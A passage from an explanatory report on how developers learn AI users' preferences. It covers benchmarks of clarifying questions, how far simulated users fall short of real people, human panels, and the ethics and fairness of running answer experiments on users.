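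Results depend heavily on the task. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates from 32% to 98% among four small, older models, with lower rates when users had more hidden preferences. In one conversation, a simulated traveller who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regions, dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

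Models may also ask too little about what people want. *UserBench* (2025) reports that many models guessed early instead of probing. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), three open models asked an average of two, four and six questions, but mostly about whether a plan suited the user's goal. For one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, fewer than a fifth of the questions were purely about the goal. A developer who wants evidence about a particular gap may therefore do better to choose the question than to leave it to the model.

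#### Panels and simulated users

Most of these benchmarks simulate users, usually with another language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic such simulated users are. They paid 451 people to play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, then had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same customer-service agent.

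| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to people's behaviour and ratings (0–100) | 92.7 (one group compared with another) | 76.0 (best simulator) |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Very short messages | 29% | 1% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15% | 49% (GPT-4o) |

The simulators gave the agent more information at once than the people in the study did, and were less likely to blame it for mistakes. GPT-5.1 also overrated the conversations by 18% of the scale overall. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulator to behave more like those people, some habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Customer service may not be representative, but *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing.

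Simulation has a more basic problem when the log lacks an option. Even if a developer adjusted a simulator until it reproduced every reaction in the assistant's log, its reactions to brief advice would come from whatever else the model had learned. The log used for the adjustment would be equally consistent with Worlds A and B. Simulated users can still help find obviously broken alternatives before any real person sees them. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then checking a smaller set of tasks with people.

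Panels provide real human reactions, but their members may not react as users do. The participants in that study were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role. The close agreement between groups of participants shows that the measurements are stable, but it doesn't show that paid role-players behave like stranded passengers. In the running example, 500 panel members could rate brief advice, giving an estimate with a standard error of about two points. But they would be imagining a job offer in another city, and someone who has to answer a real offer by Friday might want more or less detail.

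### Who bears the cost

Experimental answers often benefit someone other than the person who receives them. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes exploration as sacrificing a particular person's well-being for the possible benefit of people who come later, and calls for more work on its ethics. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) raises the same concern about patients.

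Supporters of experiments can reply that refusing to experiment also harms people. In world B, for example, the cautious assistant needlessly leaves a fifth of its users dissatisfied for as long as it runs. Today's users have also benefited from trials on earlier ones. But a general benefit may not justify giving a particular person an answer that the developer expects to be worse, especially without that person's consent.

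Whether random assignment is justified depends largely on what the developer already knows. Medical researchers usually justify it by equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. A developer whose log has no brief answers to personal questions may be in this position, because the assistant's low estimate of such answers isn't based on any user reactions. If the developer has already seen 200 brief answers do 20 points worse, equipoise no longer holds, and the other 9,800 trials in the opening example would be hard to defend.

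The burden of experiments may also fall repeatedly on the same people. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) shows that an algorithm that minimizes total regret will concentrate its experiments on certain groups. Suppose brief answers lower the share of satisfied users by 20 percentage points among new users and five among experienced users, and what the assistant learns from one group applies to both. Running all 10,000 trials on experienced users would leave 500 fewer users satisfied, while dividing the trials equally between the groups would leave 1,250 fewer. The paper calls this kind of difference, here 750 users, the price of fairness, and it uses bargaining theory to decide how groups should share the burden.

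Consent would answer part of the objection. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) reviews proposals to get people to try uncertain options by paying them or by selectively telling them about others' results. Payment leaves the choice with the user, but selective information may come close to manipulation. Experiments on volunteers also identify only the volunteers' preferences. If 5% of users take part and brief answers satisfy 75% of them, the share of all users satisfied by brief answers could be anywhere from about 4% to 99%, unless we assume something about the other users.

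The conflict is smaller when the person who risks worse answers during a trial also benefits from its result. Suppose someone makes 200 requests and the assistant answers the first 25 briefly. If brief answers satisfy that person 20 percentage points less often than long ones, the trial results in five fewer satisfactory answers. If they satisfy the person 20 points more often, switching to brief answers for the remaining 175 requests produces 35 more satisfactory answers. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studies a similar tradeoff with questions instead of trials. Its simulated users start with about half of their useful preferences hidden, and the assistant can ask about things that matter only in later tasks. Someone who leaves after three requests would have to answer such questions without getting the later benefit.
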